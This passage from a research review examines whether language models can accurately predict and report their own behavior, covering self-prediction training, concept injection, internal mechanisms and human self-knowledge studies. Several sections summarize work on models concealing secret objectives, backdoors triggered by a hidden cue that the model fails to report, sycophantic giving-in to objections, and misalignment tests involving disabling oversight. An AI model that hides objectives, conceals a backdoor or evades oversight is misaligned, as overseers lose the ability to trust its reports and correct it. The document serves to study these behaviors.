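All three models improved, but the gains look modest in the last column, which is calculated from the results for each question. The two free-text questions inflate the overall scores, as they did in the benchmark results. On the other seven questions, training raised the models only to the dummy's level on average, though they beat it by 0.07 to 0.11 at choosing which of three edits was most likely to change their answer.

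Training on one kind of question often helped with others, though the pattern was irregular. Llama became better at choosing among three edits when it trained on identifying which part of a prompt mattered most (+0.148) than when it trained on choosing among edits (+0.068). Qwen got worse at predicting its full output after training on that task (from +0.489 to +0.330). In a harder version, the models trained on predicting how a judge would score their conduct in a long conversation if someone changed an earlier turn. This raised benchmark scores for Llama and GPT-OSS but lowered them for Qwen.

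Supervised training, in which the model imitates finished answers, transferred much less well. Zeng and colleagues used six training recipes to teach Llama to estimate how likely an edit was to change its answer. Its overall skill fell below the untrained model's with the three recipes that included supervised training, and rose with the three that used only reinforcement learning. For Qwen, supervised training lowered overall skill from +0.108 to −0.019. Adding reinforcement learning brought it back to +0.104, but reinforcement learning alone reached +0.129.

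The supervised models learned something about the kind of question they trained on. The best version of Llama distinguished edits that would change its answer from edits that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.73. But on other kinds of question it often wrote gibberish, which scored zero. Zeng and colleagues think that training by imitation tied the model to one form of answer. Its low scores on those other questions may therefore reflect a damaged ability to write answers more than a lack of self-knowledge.

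### When another model explains the behavior better

Zeng and colleagues also had trained models answer questions about each other. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. We would expect the opposite if self-prediction depended on privileged access. But Llama was much weaker on these questions before training, so Qwen's greater general ability could have hidden a small advantage Llama had in predicting itself.

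Qwen and GPT-OSS started closer together, and each was best at predicting itself:

| Model answering | Skill on Qwen's behavior | Skill on GPT-OSS's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

This matches the pattern Binder and colleagues found in 2024. The similarity objection applies here too, since the two models come from different families. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general ability matters at least as much as whether the model is explaining itself.

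### The moving target

In the earlier example of training that changes the behavior it describes, a model learned to report that it gives in to 30% of users' objections while its actual rate rose to 45%. Researchers could go back to the original model and train it to report 45% instead. Assume, for the sake of the example, that the rate after training is always 36 points plus 0.3 times the rate taught:

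| Round | Rate the model learns to report | Its actual rate after training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| 2 | 45% | 49.5% | 4.5 points |

Each further round would cut the error to 0.3 times its previous size, and the reported and actual rates would converge at about 51.4%. This is a fixed point, a rate that the model still has after learning to report it. But repeated measurement doesn't always lead to a fixed point. If the rate after training were 81% minus 1.2 times the rate taught, the first round would give the same result, but the second would produce a rate of 27% and an error of 18 points, and the errors would keep growing.

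Even when the method works, the model gives in to 51% of objections, up from 30% originally. Its self-report is now accurate, but it describes a model that behaves worse. The first measurement would have been more useful to someone who wanted to know about the original model.

Blandfort and Pawar looked for this problem in four models, using yes-or-no questions about attitudes and behavior where "yes" sometimes expresses the behavior and sometimes denies it. Each training example showed the model a few related questions and asked how many times out of 100 it would answer yes to questions like these, with its measured rate as the correct answer. They then tested the models on categories left out of training, using the gap between how often a model affirmed a behavior when that meant saying "yes" and when it meant saying "no". Models differ much more in this gap than in how often they say yes.

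| Model | Correlation of self-report with behavior before training | Trained model's self-report and its new behavior | Trained model's self-report and its old behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

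Only Qwen clearly gave reports that partly described its behavior before training. Gemma and DeepSeek changed little, so their reports fit their behavior before and after training about equally well. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, which changed most, also described its old behavior, but the figures they give for it suggest the opposite. The size of the problem seems to vary by model, and one round of training isn't enough to test whether repeated rounds would solve it.

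Zeng and colleagues tried a related remedy, measuring the model again at intervals during training and updating the correct answers. In supervised training with the best answer format, this made training take 25% to 60% longer and didn't help, apparently because the model's behavior had hardly changed. In reinforcement learning, it lowered the AUROC from 0.70 to between 0.51 and 0.67. Updating the answers is probably worthwhile only when a check shows that the behavior has changed substantially.

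Training can also make a model easier to predict by making it more typical. After Blandfort and Pawar trained Gemma, its self-reports about how it treats different applicants in DiscrimEval became more accurate, with the correlation rising by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, which leaves a gain of 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma. The same subtraction leaves gains of between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three models.

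They then tried to teach a model only what distinguishes it from others, by asking how many more or fewer times it would say yes than a typical model (for example, "−17"). This raised the remaining DiscrimEval gain to 0.40 for Gemma, but it barely changed the result for Llama (0.11) and removed the gain for DeepSeek (−0.04). Neither kind of training consistently improved results on the other evaluations.

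Training models to predict single replies didn't carry over to describing their general tendencies either. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 questions like those Binder and colleagues used. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, compared with 43.2% for always giving the most common answer. But the correlation between its self-reports and its measured dispositions only rose from 0.18 to 0.19, and the other three models showed a similar pattern. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can find its next reply in the computation it is already running, but that no single computation contains how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. One test would be to compare a model's estimate of that rate for a whole set of questions with the average of its separate predictions for each question.

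### Learning to forecast failure

Forecasts of success have a simpler training signal, because every attempt ends in success or failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* used this signal to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household explored through text. At each step, the agent wrote an action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each training task, and each attempt's outcome became the label for all its steps.

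The reward for a stated confidence c (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) used the Brier rule:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. For an agent with a 20% chance of success, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, while stating 50% earns 0.75 and stating 0% earns 0.80. The agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating in either direction. The full reward also included a bonus for correct formatting and one for keeping confidence away from the extremes or spreading it out. The choice of rule mattered little. In a separate experiment on recorded shopping tasks, six different rules gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without any reward for confidence.

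A forecaster can score well in ALFWorld by counting steps. If successful attempts end after 10 steps and failed ones run for 50, every step after the tenth belongs to a failure, so confidence that falls over time will separate successes from failures quite well. The study measured this with a baseline that uses only the step number and ranks earlier steps as more likely to succeed. Across all steps, the baseline's AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent and at most 0.80 for the trained ones. An agent that can't beat this baseline may have learned nothing about how its attempt is going.

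In the first three steps, the baseline has almost nothing to work with, and its AUROC falls to 0.50. Scores there are better evidence of foresight:

| Agent | AUROC, first three steps | AUROC, first step | Average confidence, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.69 | 0.56 | 48% |
| Rewarded only for format and task success | 0.71 | 0.57 | 47% |
| Also rewarded for accurate confidence (four versions) | 0.74–0.79 | 0.64–0.70 | 8–16% |

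The agents' success rate stayed at about 20%. The drop in confidence greatly improved calibration, but an agent could achieve most of that improvement by learning that it usually fails. The AUROCs are more informative, since an agent that always reported the same confidence would score 0.50. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

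Training helped the agent mostly by teaching it to recognize hard tasks sooner, rather than to recognize when an attempt was going badly. It did not clearly improve the agent's ability to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, although few tasks had both outcomes. In TextWorld, a second text environment, this ability improved somewhat early in attempts, but the trained agent's AUROC over the first three steps was still only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

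This makes the forecasts useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but less useful for deciding when to stop an attempt. They also provide little evidence of self-knowledge, because a task that is hard for this agent may be hard for any small model. The study didn't test whether a different model could learn the same forecasts from the same records.

### Self-recognition training and misalignment

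Training a model to answer a question about itself can also change behavior that seems unrelated to the question. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-recognition training protects models from the broad harmfulness that narrow fine-tuning can cause. They used 2,000 pairs of news summaries to train GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B to pick their own summary over one by an older Claude model. They induced misalignment by fine-tuning the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or unpopular tastes in art, and measured it with four tests, including scenarios about disabling oversight and framing a colleague.

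Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes raised its average misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49. Training it afterwards on self-recognition reversed most of this increase, but so did training on the controls, which were correct financial advice, correct medical advice and general knowledge. Each of the four lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08. On Qwen, self-recognition was the least effective of the four.

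A control experiment with word counting suggests why such different kinds of training can work. In Qwen, training on word counting reduced misalignment from unpopular tastes and risky financial advice, which had both made the model worse at counting words, but not misalignment from bad medical advice, which had made it better. Repairing a damaged skill may therefore restore the model's behavior more generally, whether or not the skill concerns the model itself.

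When the protective training came first, the results depended more on the type of training. On GPT-4.1, only self-recognition training lowered all four misalignment measures. On Qwen, training on correct financial or medical advice worsened the misalignment later caused by risky financial advice. Self-recognition training did no substantial harm in any combination tested. On Seed-OSS, however, training on correct medical advice protected better against risky financial advice than self-recognition training did.

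Tagade and colleagues also reversed the intervention by randomly labeling one summary in each pair as the model's own. This increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed-OSS, whether it came before or after the harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers could not measure their misalignment. They see the increase in the other two models as evidence that a disrupted identity contributes to misalignment. But random labels also teach a model to answer arbitrarily. A control with random labels on a question unrelated to authorship would help separate the two effects.

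In another experiment, they mixed GPT-4.1's original descriptions of itself into the harmful training data. This reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary harmless examples did. Training the original model on self-descriptions from a misaligned GPT-4.1 made it misaligned too. The defenses worked less well when the harmful data was insecure code, which had left GPT-4.1's answers to "Who are you?" mostly unchanged.

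None of this requires the model to know itself better. Tagade and colleagues say that their results don't depend on whether a model's ability to pick its own summary counts as genuine self-knowledge. Their experiments show that training a model on questions about itself can affect safety, which is a reason to measure its behavior again after any such training.

### Training models to admit what they know

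A model may withhold information it already has. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it objectives in its instructions, told it to keep them secret, and questioned it about them. The original model always denied having a secret objective, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and rarely confessed to one it didn't have, for an F1 score of 0.98.

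The effect depended on training the model to make the mistakes as well as admit them. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model only read the wrong answers as part of the conversation. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. On hard questions that it consistently got wrong, training it to judge its answers correctly mostly failed to make it more open about its objectives.

The training changed the model's willingness to report its objective, since the objective was written in the prompt and the model only had to repeat it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for objectives a model acquires in training and can't put into words. The training also made the model less likely to follow its system instructions when a user contradicted them (61% of the time, down from 72%), which may explain some of the confessions.

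### Better accuracy and better access

Suppose a model and an outsider both predict the model's behavior with 55% accuracy, and both reach 75% after training on the same examples. The model's self-reports have become much more accurate, but this doesn't show that its access to itself has improved, because the outsider improved just as much. If the outsider had reached only 65%, privileged access or similarity might explain the 10-point difference.

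Karvonen and colleagues came close to the first case, using behavior found in ordinary conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, saying that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9 when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and trained models to say whether a given edit would change their behavior. The improvement carried over to new conversations and to a different test in which someone adds a hint to a question. But a second model trained on the first model's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the first model did.

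The Gemma example suggests how an outsider could do this. Anyone who knows that names easily mislead language models could guess that renaming the parameters would help. A model trained on thousands of examples would learn many regularities of this kind.

An auditor who only wants accurate forecasts may not need a model with special access to its own behavior. If forecasts can be accurate without that access, the auditor could also train a separate model to make them, which would leave the audited model's behavior unchanged and avoid relying on its willingness to answer. Special access would matter most for behavior no one has measured, because an outsider would have no examples to learn from.

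## How self-reports are produced inside the model

Several different processes could lead a model to the same correct statement about itself. The model might work out its reply and then describe it, or fine-tuning might have changed its behavior and its self-descriptions in the same way. It could also use one stored preference both to choose and to describe its choices, or simply describe AI assistants in general. Researchers have begun to distinguish these possibilities by changing parts of a network and checking whether behavior and self-reports change together.

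### Self-simulation

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. Binder and colleagues' self-simulation hypothesis is that, within one pass, a model can compute what it would output and then work out a property of that output. For example, a model might be asked whether its continuation of the sequence 1, 4, 6 would be even or odd. By the middle layers, its activations might give "2" a probability of 60%, "8" 30% and "9" 10%, just as they would if it were continuing the sequence. Later layers would then turn these into a 90% probability of "even", without the model ever writing the number itself.

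A model can't generate a long reply in a single forward pass before reporting on it. A 200-token movie review takes 200 forward passes, each of which depends on the tokens from earlier passes, but a model that has to state the review's sentiment without writing it first gets only one. It could still guess correctly if it were already disposed to review the movie favorably or unfavorably.

The evidence for self-simulation comes from behavior. A more direct test would be to replace the middle-layer representation of "2" with that of "7" and check whether the prediction changes to "odd".

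Naphade and colleagues found an apparent exception to the limit on long outputs. They asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. To see why prediction might help, they compared the two kinds of response in Qwen3-32B. The responses diverged at layer 60, where the prediction question made the model spread its attention more evenly over the prompt. Copying that attention pattern into an immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the difference. The researchers suggest that spreading attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may be giving a more considered quick answer without simulating its later reasoning.

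A model might also learn to predict its replies from ordinary training. Naphade and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to use randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its replies to 500 prompts. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" But the correct answer was the trained word, so a model that ignored the question and replied to the prompt would also have answered correctly.

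Binder and colleagues suggest that self-simulation could also explain confidence. A model would compute its possible answers and convert the probability of the most likely one into words such as "80% confident". Lindsey describes an earlier case study that suggests another route. In the model studied, the mechanism that judged whether it knew about an entity seemed to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieved facts about it, so a familiar name could make a model confident even when it lacks the particular fact.

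### A shared direction for behavior and description

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can teach a habit by adding nearly the same vector to a model's activations whatever the text is about. They trained Gemma 3 12B to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices, then measured what the LoRA adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about Admiral Nelson. For almost every pair of tokens, the added vectors lay along nearly the same line, with a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1.

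They then replaced the adapter with a single steering vector, trained on the choices and added just before the model's answer. The steered model described its attitude to risk at least as well as the fine-tuned one. When they translated the safe model's vector into words, the list included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for reduction in several languages, as well as the unrelated word "clarinet". This suggests that the same vector makes the model both choose the safe option and describe itself as safe.

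Bozoukov and colleagues extended the test to insecure code and the Make Me Say game, using the smallest possible adapter. For a layer with input x, a rank-1 adapter adds

Δh = c(a · x)b

where a and b are learned lists of numbers and c is a fixed scale. Since a · x is a single number, the input can change the size or sign of the push but never its line, which is set by b. These are the percentages of answers that counted as correct self-descriptions:

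| Change to the model | Lotteries | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Steering vector extracted from the adapter's changes | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

The rank-1 scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each task. Even so, a vector trained only on examples of the behavior was enough to produce most of the self-descriptions.

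Bozoukov and colleagues also looked for a general self-awareness direction by training the same Qwen model separately on lotteries and insecure code. The cosine similarities between the two sets of vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and from −0.01 to 0.02 for vectors found by the same method. After they removed the part of each lottery vector that pointed along a code vector, at least 92% of the self-descriptions were still correct. They conclude that the model may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different tasks. But we would expect vectors for gambling and security flaws to differ anyway, because they represent different things. The model could still use the same components elsewhere in the network to describe both tendencies.

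The backdoor version of the lottery task shows that a shared direction does not always produce a correct report. Wang and colleagues found that one fixed vector, added whether or not the trigger was present, could make the model gamble only after the trigger. They suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to when it answers, so that it picks up information favoring risk if the trigger is there. Restoring the original attention queries, which determine what the model attends to, removed the effect. Such a vector need not represent risk or the existence of a backdoor, which may be why the model failed to report one.

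Wang and colleagues hypothesize that training finds a concept the model already has, but their results on another task complicate this. When they repeatedly trained vectors to stand for the same hidden mathematical function, the vectors had little similarity to one another or to the model's usual representation of that function. Different vectors can therefore have the same effect, and a vector that produces the effect may not correspond to one recognizable concept.

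### A stored preference that both tasks use

A single direction poorly explains how a model can report hundreds of random preference weights. To study how a model comes to report such weights, Atkinson and colleagues compared two checkpoints of Qwen3-32B, one from before its reports became accurate and one from after. The model's choices barely improved between the two. They suspected that the preferences had moved within the network.

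To locate the preferences, they removed the adapter from more and more of the 64 layers, starting from either end, and found the point where half of its effect was gone. This point came five or six layers earlier in the checkpoint that reported accurately. The location could matter because a layer can affect only the layers after it. If the computation for describing preferences happens around layer 40, a preference that first appears at layer 49 comes too late to be described but can still influence a choice between A and B.

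Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which had learned to choose well but not to report accurately. They trained adapters on only part of its 40 layers:

| Layers that could change | Accuracy of reports |
|---|---|
| All 40 | Poor |
| First 10, 15 or 20 | Much better |
| All except the first 5, 10 or 15 | Negative correlation with choices |
| All except the first 20, 25, 30 or 35 | About zero |

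Restricting training to the early layers made the model store its preferences there, and its reports improved. Having fewer trainable weights can't explain the improvement, because restricting training to the late layers did not help. The negative correlations may also help explain the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models whose reports pointed the wrong way. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that those models store their preferences only in late layers, in a form that leads to wrong reports.

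They then asked whether accurate reporters use the same parts of the network for choosing and for reporting. On top of each checkpoint, they trained small adapters for individual new characters, using the same data for both checkpoints. This gave 32 pairs of models that all chose well, although only the ones built on the later checkpoint reported accurately. The researchers gradually turned each adapter on and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the choices and to the reports. This produced two lists of contributions, u and w, which they compared with

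attribution similarity = (u · w) / (‖u‖‖w‖)

Suppose a model has three components that contribute (2, 2, 0) to its reports. If they contribute (3, 1, 0) to its choices, the similarity between the two sets of contributions is 0.89. If they instead contribute (0, 1, 3) to its choices, so that choices depend mostly on the third component, the similarity is 0.22.

In the experiment, similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36). In accurate reporters, contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In inaccurate reporters, contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choices peaked at layer 49.

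Because these scores are estimates, Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They switched on only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that these models use many of the same weights to make choices and to produce reports.

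This result is weaker evidence that attribution similarity can identify accurate reporters in general. Every accurate model was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint, so the measure might be detecting some other difference between the checkpoints. A separate analysis avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint. It found a correlation of only 0.20 between attribution similarity and report accuracy, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

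The scores of the two groups also overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that reports accurately despite low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", meaning it gives the right answer through a process unrelated to its choices.

### A general picture of AI assistants

Ordinary assistants may have no comparable stored quantity to report when asked how often they give in to objections. Neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar propose that assistants answer from a general picture of AI assistants, learned from text about such systems. This would explain why their models' answers were stable, agreed with one another, and described other models nearly as well as the model that gave them.

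Their further argument concerns what a single response can contain. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gives in on question i, its overall rate across N questions is

R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Suppose a model has a 10%, 20% and 60% chance of giving in on three law questions, so its overall rate is 30%. While it processes the third question, its activations may contain the 60%, but they don't need to represent the 30%. Training can therefore teach a model to report a property of its next reply using information already present. Blandfort and Pawar argue that training a model to report an overall rate can only add a learned fact, such as "I give in on about 30% of law questions".

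This explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, fits their finding that training models to predict single replies did little to improve the models' descriptions of their general tendencies. One test would be to have a model write its answer to each question before predicting its own behavior. If its predictions improved, the model may be able to simulate itself but not do so spontaneously.

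The argument does not apply to every disposition. A model that always gambles also has a rate across situations, but the same push toward risk is present in each response, so the model has something to report. An ordinary tendency such as sycophancy could work the same way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites earlier work in which steering vectors increased it. But a constant push would at most let a model report that it is generally agreeable. The model could not tell from that push whether it gives in more often on law than on algebra, the kind of difference that Blandfort and Pawar's main score measures.

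### What concept injection adds

Concept injection tests whether a model can report an internal state that researchers have just created. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording a Claude model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, added one of the vectors to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. The model succeeded only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly.

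Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors produced no extra yes answers to unrelated questions, so the successes weren't just a general tendency to say yes. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

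Naming the concept is less surprising than noticing the injection, since adding a vector for bread naturally makes a model more likely to mention bread. To notice it, the model has to respond to the fact that its activations don't fit the conversation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how Gemma 3 27B does this:

1. Just after the injection, many features in the network become more active as the injection gets stronger. The study calls them evidence carriers.
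2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers, which normally promote the answer "No".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

Resetting the main gates to their normal activity cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. To test naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought. With this opening in place, the same reset cut the model's success at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detecting and naming rely on largely different mechanisms.

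The ability to notice injections comes from post-training. The base model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared after preference training with DPO. Models also show only part of this ability by default. Adding one trained vector to Gemma raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without causing false reports. A single vector similarly improved reports in the work on reporting adapters.

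Part of this detection may be indirect. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald found that some of it can arise because the injected concept makes the prompt seem unusual to the model. Detection would still depend on the internal state, but the model would be reacting to the prompt rather than to the state itself.

Lindsey thinks models may use a similar introspective mechanism to describe learned tendencies, since Wang and colleagues could produce both the behavior and the description with a steering vector. Fine-tuning a model to gamble is, in effect, permanent concept injection. To answer "risk or safety?", the model only has to name the concept, which is easier than noticing that something unusual is present. Detecting a backdoor is more like the harder task, and Wang and colleagues' model failed at it.

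A mechanism for noticing anomalies may also do little to help a model describe its dispositions, because its usual tendencies are not anomalies. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) avoids this limitation by training models to report states that occur in normal use. Some models send each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts, and Geiping's models learned to identify which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word. With 256 experts, a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. This supports the idea that training can connect a report to information in a single response. It doesn't show that the model could report how often it lies under pressure, which depends on many responses.

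### Whether a common cause is self-knowledge

If a single change makes a model both gamble and describe itself as a gambler, there is a reasonable case that the model knows something about itself. The description is correct because of the same change that produced the behavior, so reversing that change should alter both, whereas a memorized description would stay the same. Atkinson and colleagues accept a shared immediate cause as evidence that a report is grounded in the behavior, and they call a report introspective if it is both accurate and grounded.

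The opposing view is that the model has only been pushed toward a word. In Lindsey's example, researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins with "I am thinking about", which is an ordinary way to answer, and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is accurate and the right internal state caused it, but the model need not have represented that state before completing the sentence. A shared direction also lacks the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues require.

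Even when a behavior and the model's report of it have a common cause, the report can be wrong. Suppose later training blocks the gambling at a point in the network that affects choices but not descriptions. The common cause would still make the model say "risk", but the report would now be false. Kocielnik and colleagues found that behavior and self-description can change separately, which suggests this can happen in practice.

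When the same internal cause produces both a model's behavior and its report of that behavior, the model has self-knowledge in the modest sense that it reports on itself correctly. This is more useful to an auditor than a memorized description, but it isn't introspection under Lindsey's stricter definition. The case for self-knowledge is stronger when the cause is stored preferences than when it is a shared direction, because the report then depends on the detailed information that determines the model's choices, not just on a tendency to mention risk.

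### Which account fits which report

No single account covers all the results. These are the best matches so far, with findings that would count against them:

| Kind of self-report | Best-fitting account | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A property of the next short reply | Self-simulation | Changing the answer in the middle layers leaves the prediction unchanged |
| One broad habit learned in fine-tuning | Shared direction | Canceling the direction stops the habit but not the description |
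| Many specific learned preferences | Stored preferences used by both tasks | Accurate and inaccurate reporters built on the same checkpoint share weights equally |
| Rates of behavior in an ordinary assistant | General picture of assistants | The model's activations reveal its own rates as it answers |

Some reports probably combine these processes. When a model predicts whether it will solve a problem, it may simulate an answer, recognize a familiar topic, and rely on what it has read about the limits of AI. As the authorship direction in Llama-3-8B showed, a direction that controls what a model says about itself can make those statements accurate only if it also varies with the fact being reported.

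## Human self-knowledge as a comparison

Psychologists were already arguing in the 1970s about whether a correct self-report requires inside information, and they compared people with outside observers to find out. Several controls used in studies of language models are versions of theirs. The human results also show that self-reports can be poor even after a lifetime of practice.

### Explaining one's own choices

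Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, so they are right only when the real cause is a plausible one. In a test by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a job applicant's file. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would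 affect them. These are the correlations:

| Quality rated | Participants' reports and true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The agreement about intelligence is weak evidence, since two groups that are both right have to agree. The other three rows are stronger evidence, because participants made much the same mistakes as people who had read nothing.

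Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a self-report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. They also suggested asking stockbrokers how a neighboring stockbroker weighs evidence, which is close to the generic-subject control. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' answers about AI agents in general predicted the models' behavior about as well as their answers about themselves did, a result similar to that of the job study.

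Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the theory was unfalsifiable, that it defined causes in a way that put them out of participants' reach, and that a reanalysis of the job study showed clear evidence of access. The job study illustrates the complaint about causes, because a "true effect" there is a difference between the average ratings of two groups, and each participant belonged to only one of them. The study's correlations also rest on just five details, so a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.91.

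Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively and that cues about the expected answer could explain their new data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision, while introspection would concern the decision process itself. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that some people might have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly.

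A newer experiment found much better self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or between movies that differed on nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from each person's choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. Decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded.

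Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. Observers' correlations were lower than people's own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. This is good evidence of privileged access, though people may also have known something about their tastes before the experiment. Farber (2026) found far less insight into food choices. Only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from picking one of the nine attributes at random. But each person made only 27 choices, too few to estimate nine weights well.

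In the closest experiment on models, by Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o's reports of its random weights had a correlation of 0.54 with its choices. That is about as accurate as people were about movies, and GPT-4o could not look back at its choices when it reported. However, Plunkett and colleagues did not test how well an observer could estimate the weights from the same choices, so the human study is stronger evidence of privileged access.

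*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people who become more accurate about a mental process after training may only have become better at inferring it. It suggests training them on something unrelated, such as mindfulness meditation, which should give them no new information to infer from. The same problem applies to models, but most self-report training instead gives them records of the behavior they are asked to report.

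### Forecasting one's own conduct

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people who expect to be more generous than their peers are too cynical about the peers or too kind to themselves. They were too kind to themselves. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives figures from three of the pair's experiments:

| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | What people did |
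|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

Epley and Dunning concluded that people mispredict their own behavior partly because they are unwilling to apply base rates to themselves, though they readily use them to predict others. Dunning adds that people predict their own conduct from their intentions. Models, like people, made flattering predictions about themselves.

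Self-forecasts could be too high on average and still identify who will act. In one voting study, however, people's forecasts of their own voting correlated at 0.51 with whether they voted, only slightly higher than the 0.48 for forecasts by peers who knew five facts about them. These figures aren't comparable with Blandfort and Pawar's correlations for models, because the voting study tested predictions of which people would vote, while Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of the situations in which one model would misbehave.

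Dunning also describes an experiment that varied the situation. Students predicted whether they would help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, either alone or in a group of three. They put their own chance of helping at about 90% in both cases, but expected other students' rate to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. The actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. So the students knew roughly how much being in a group reduces helping, but did not apply this to themselves. Models showed a similar split on questions about misuse under pressure, but not in most of the other evaluations.

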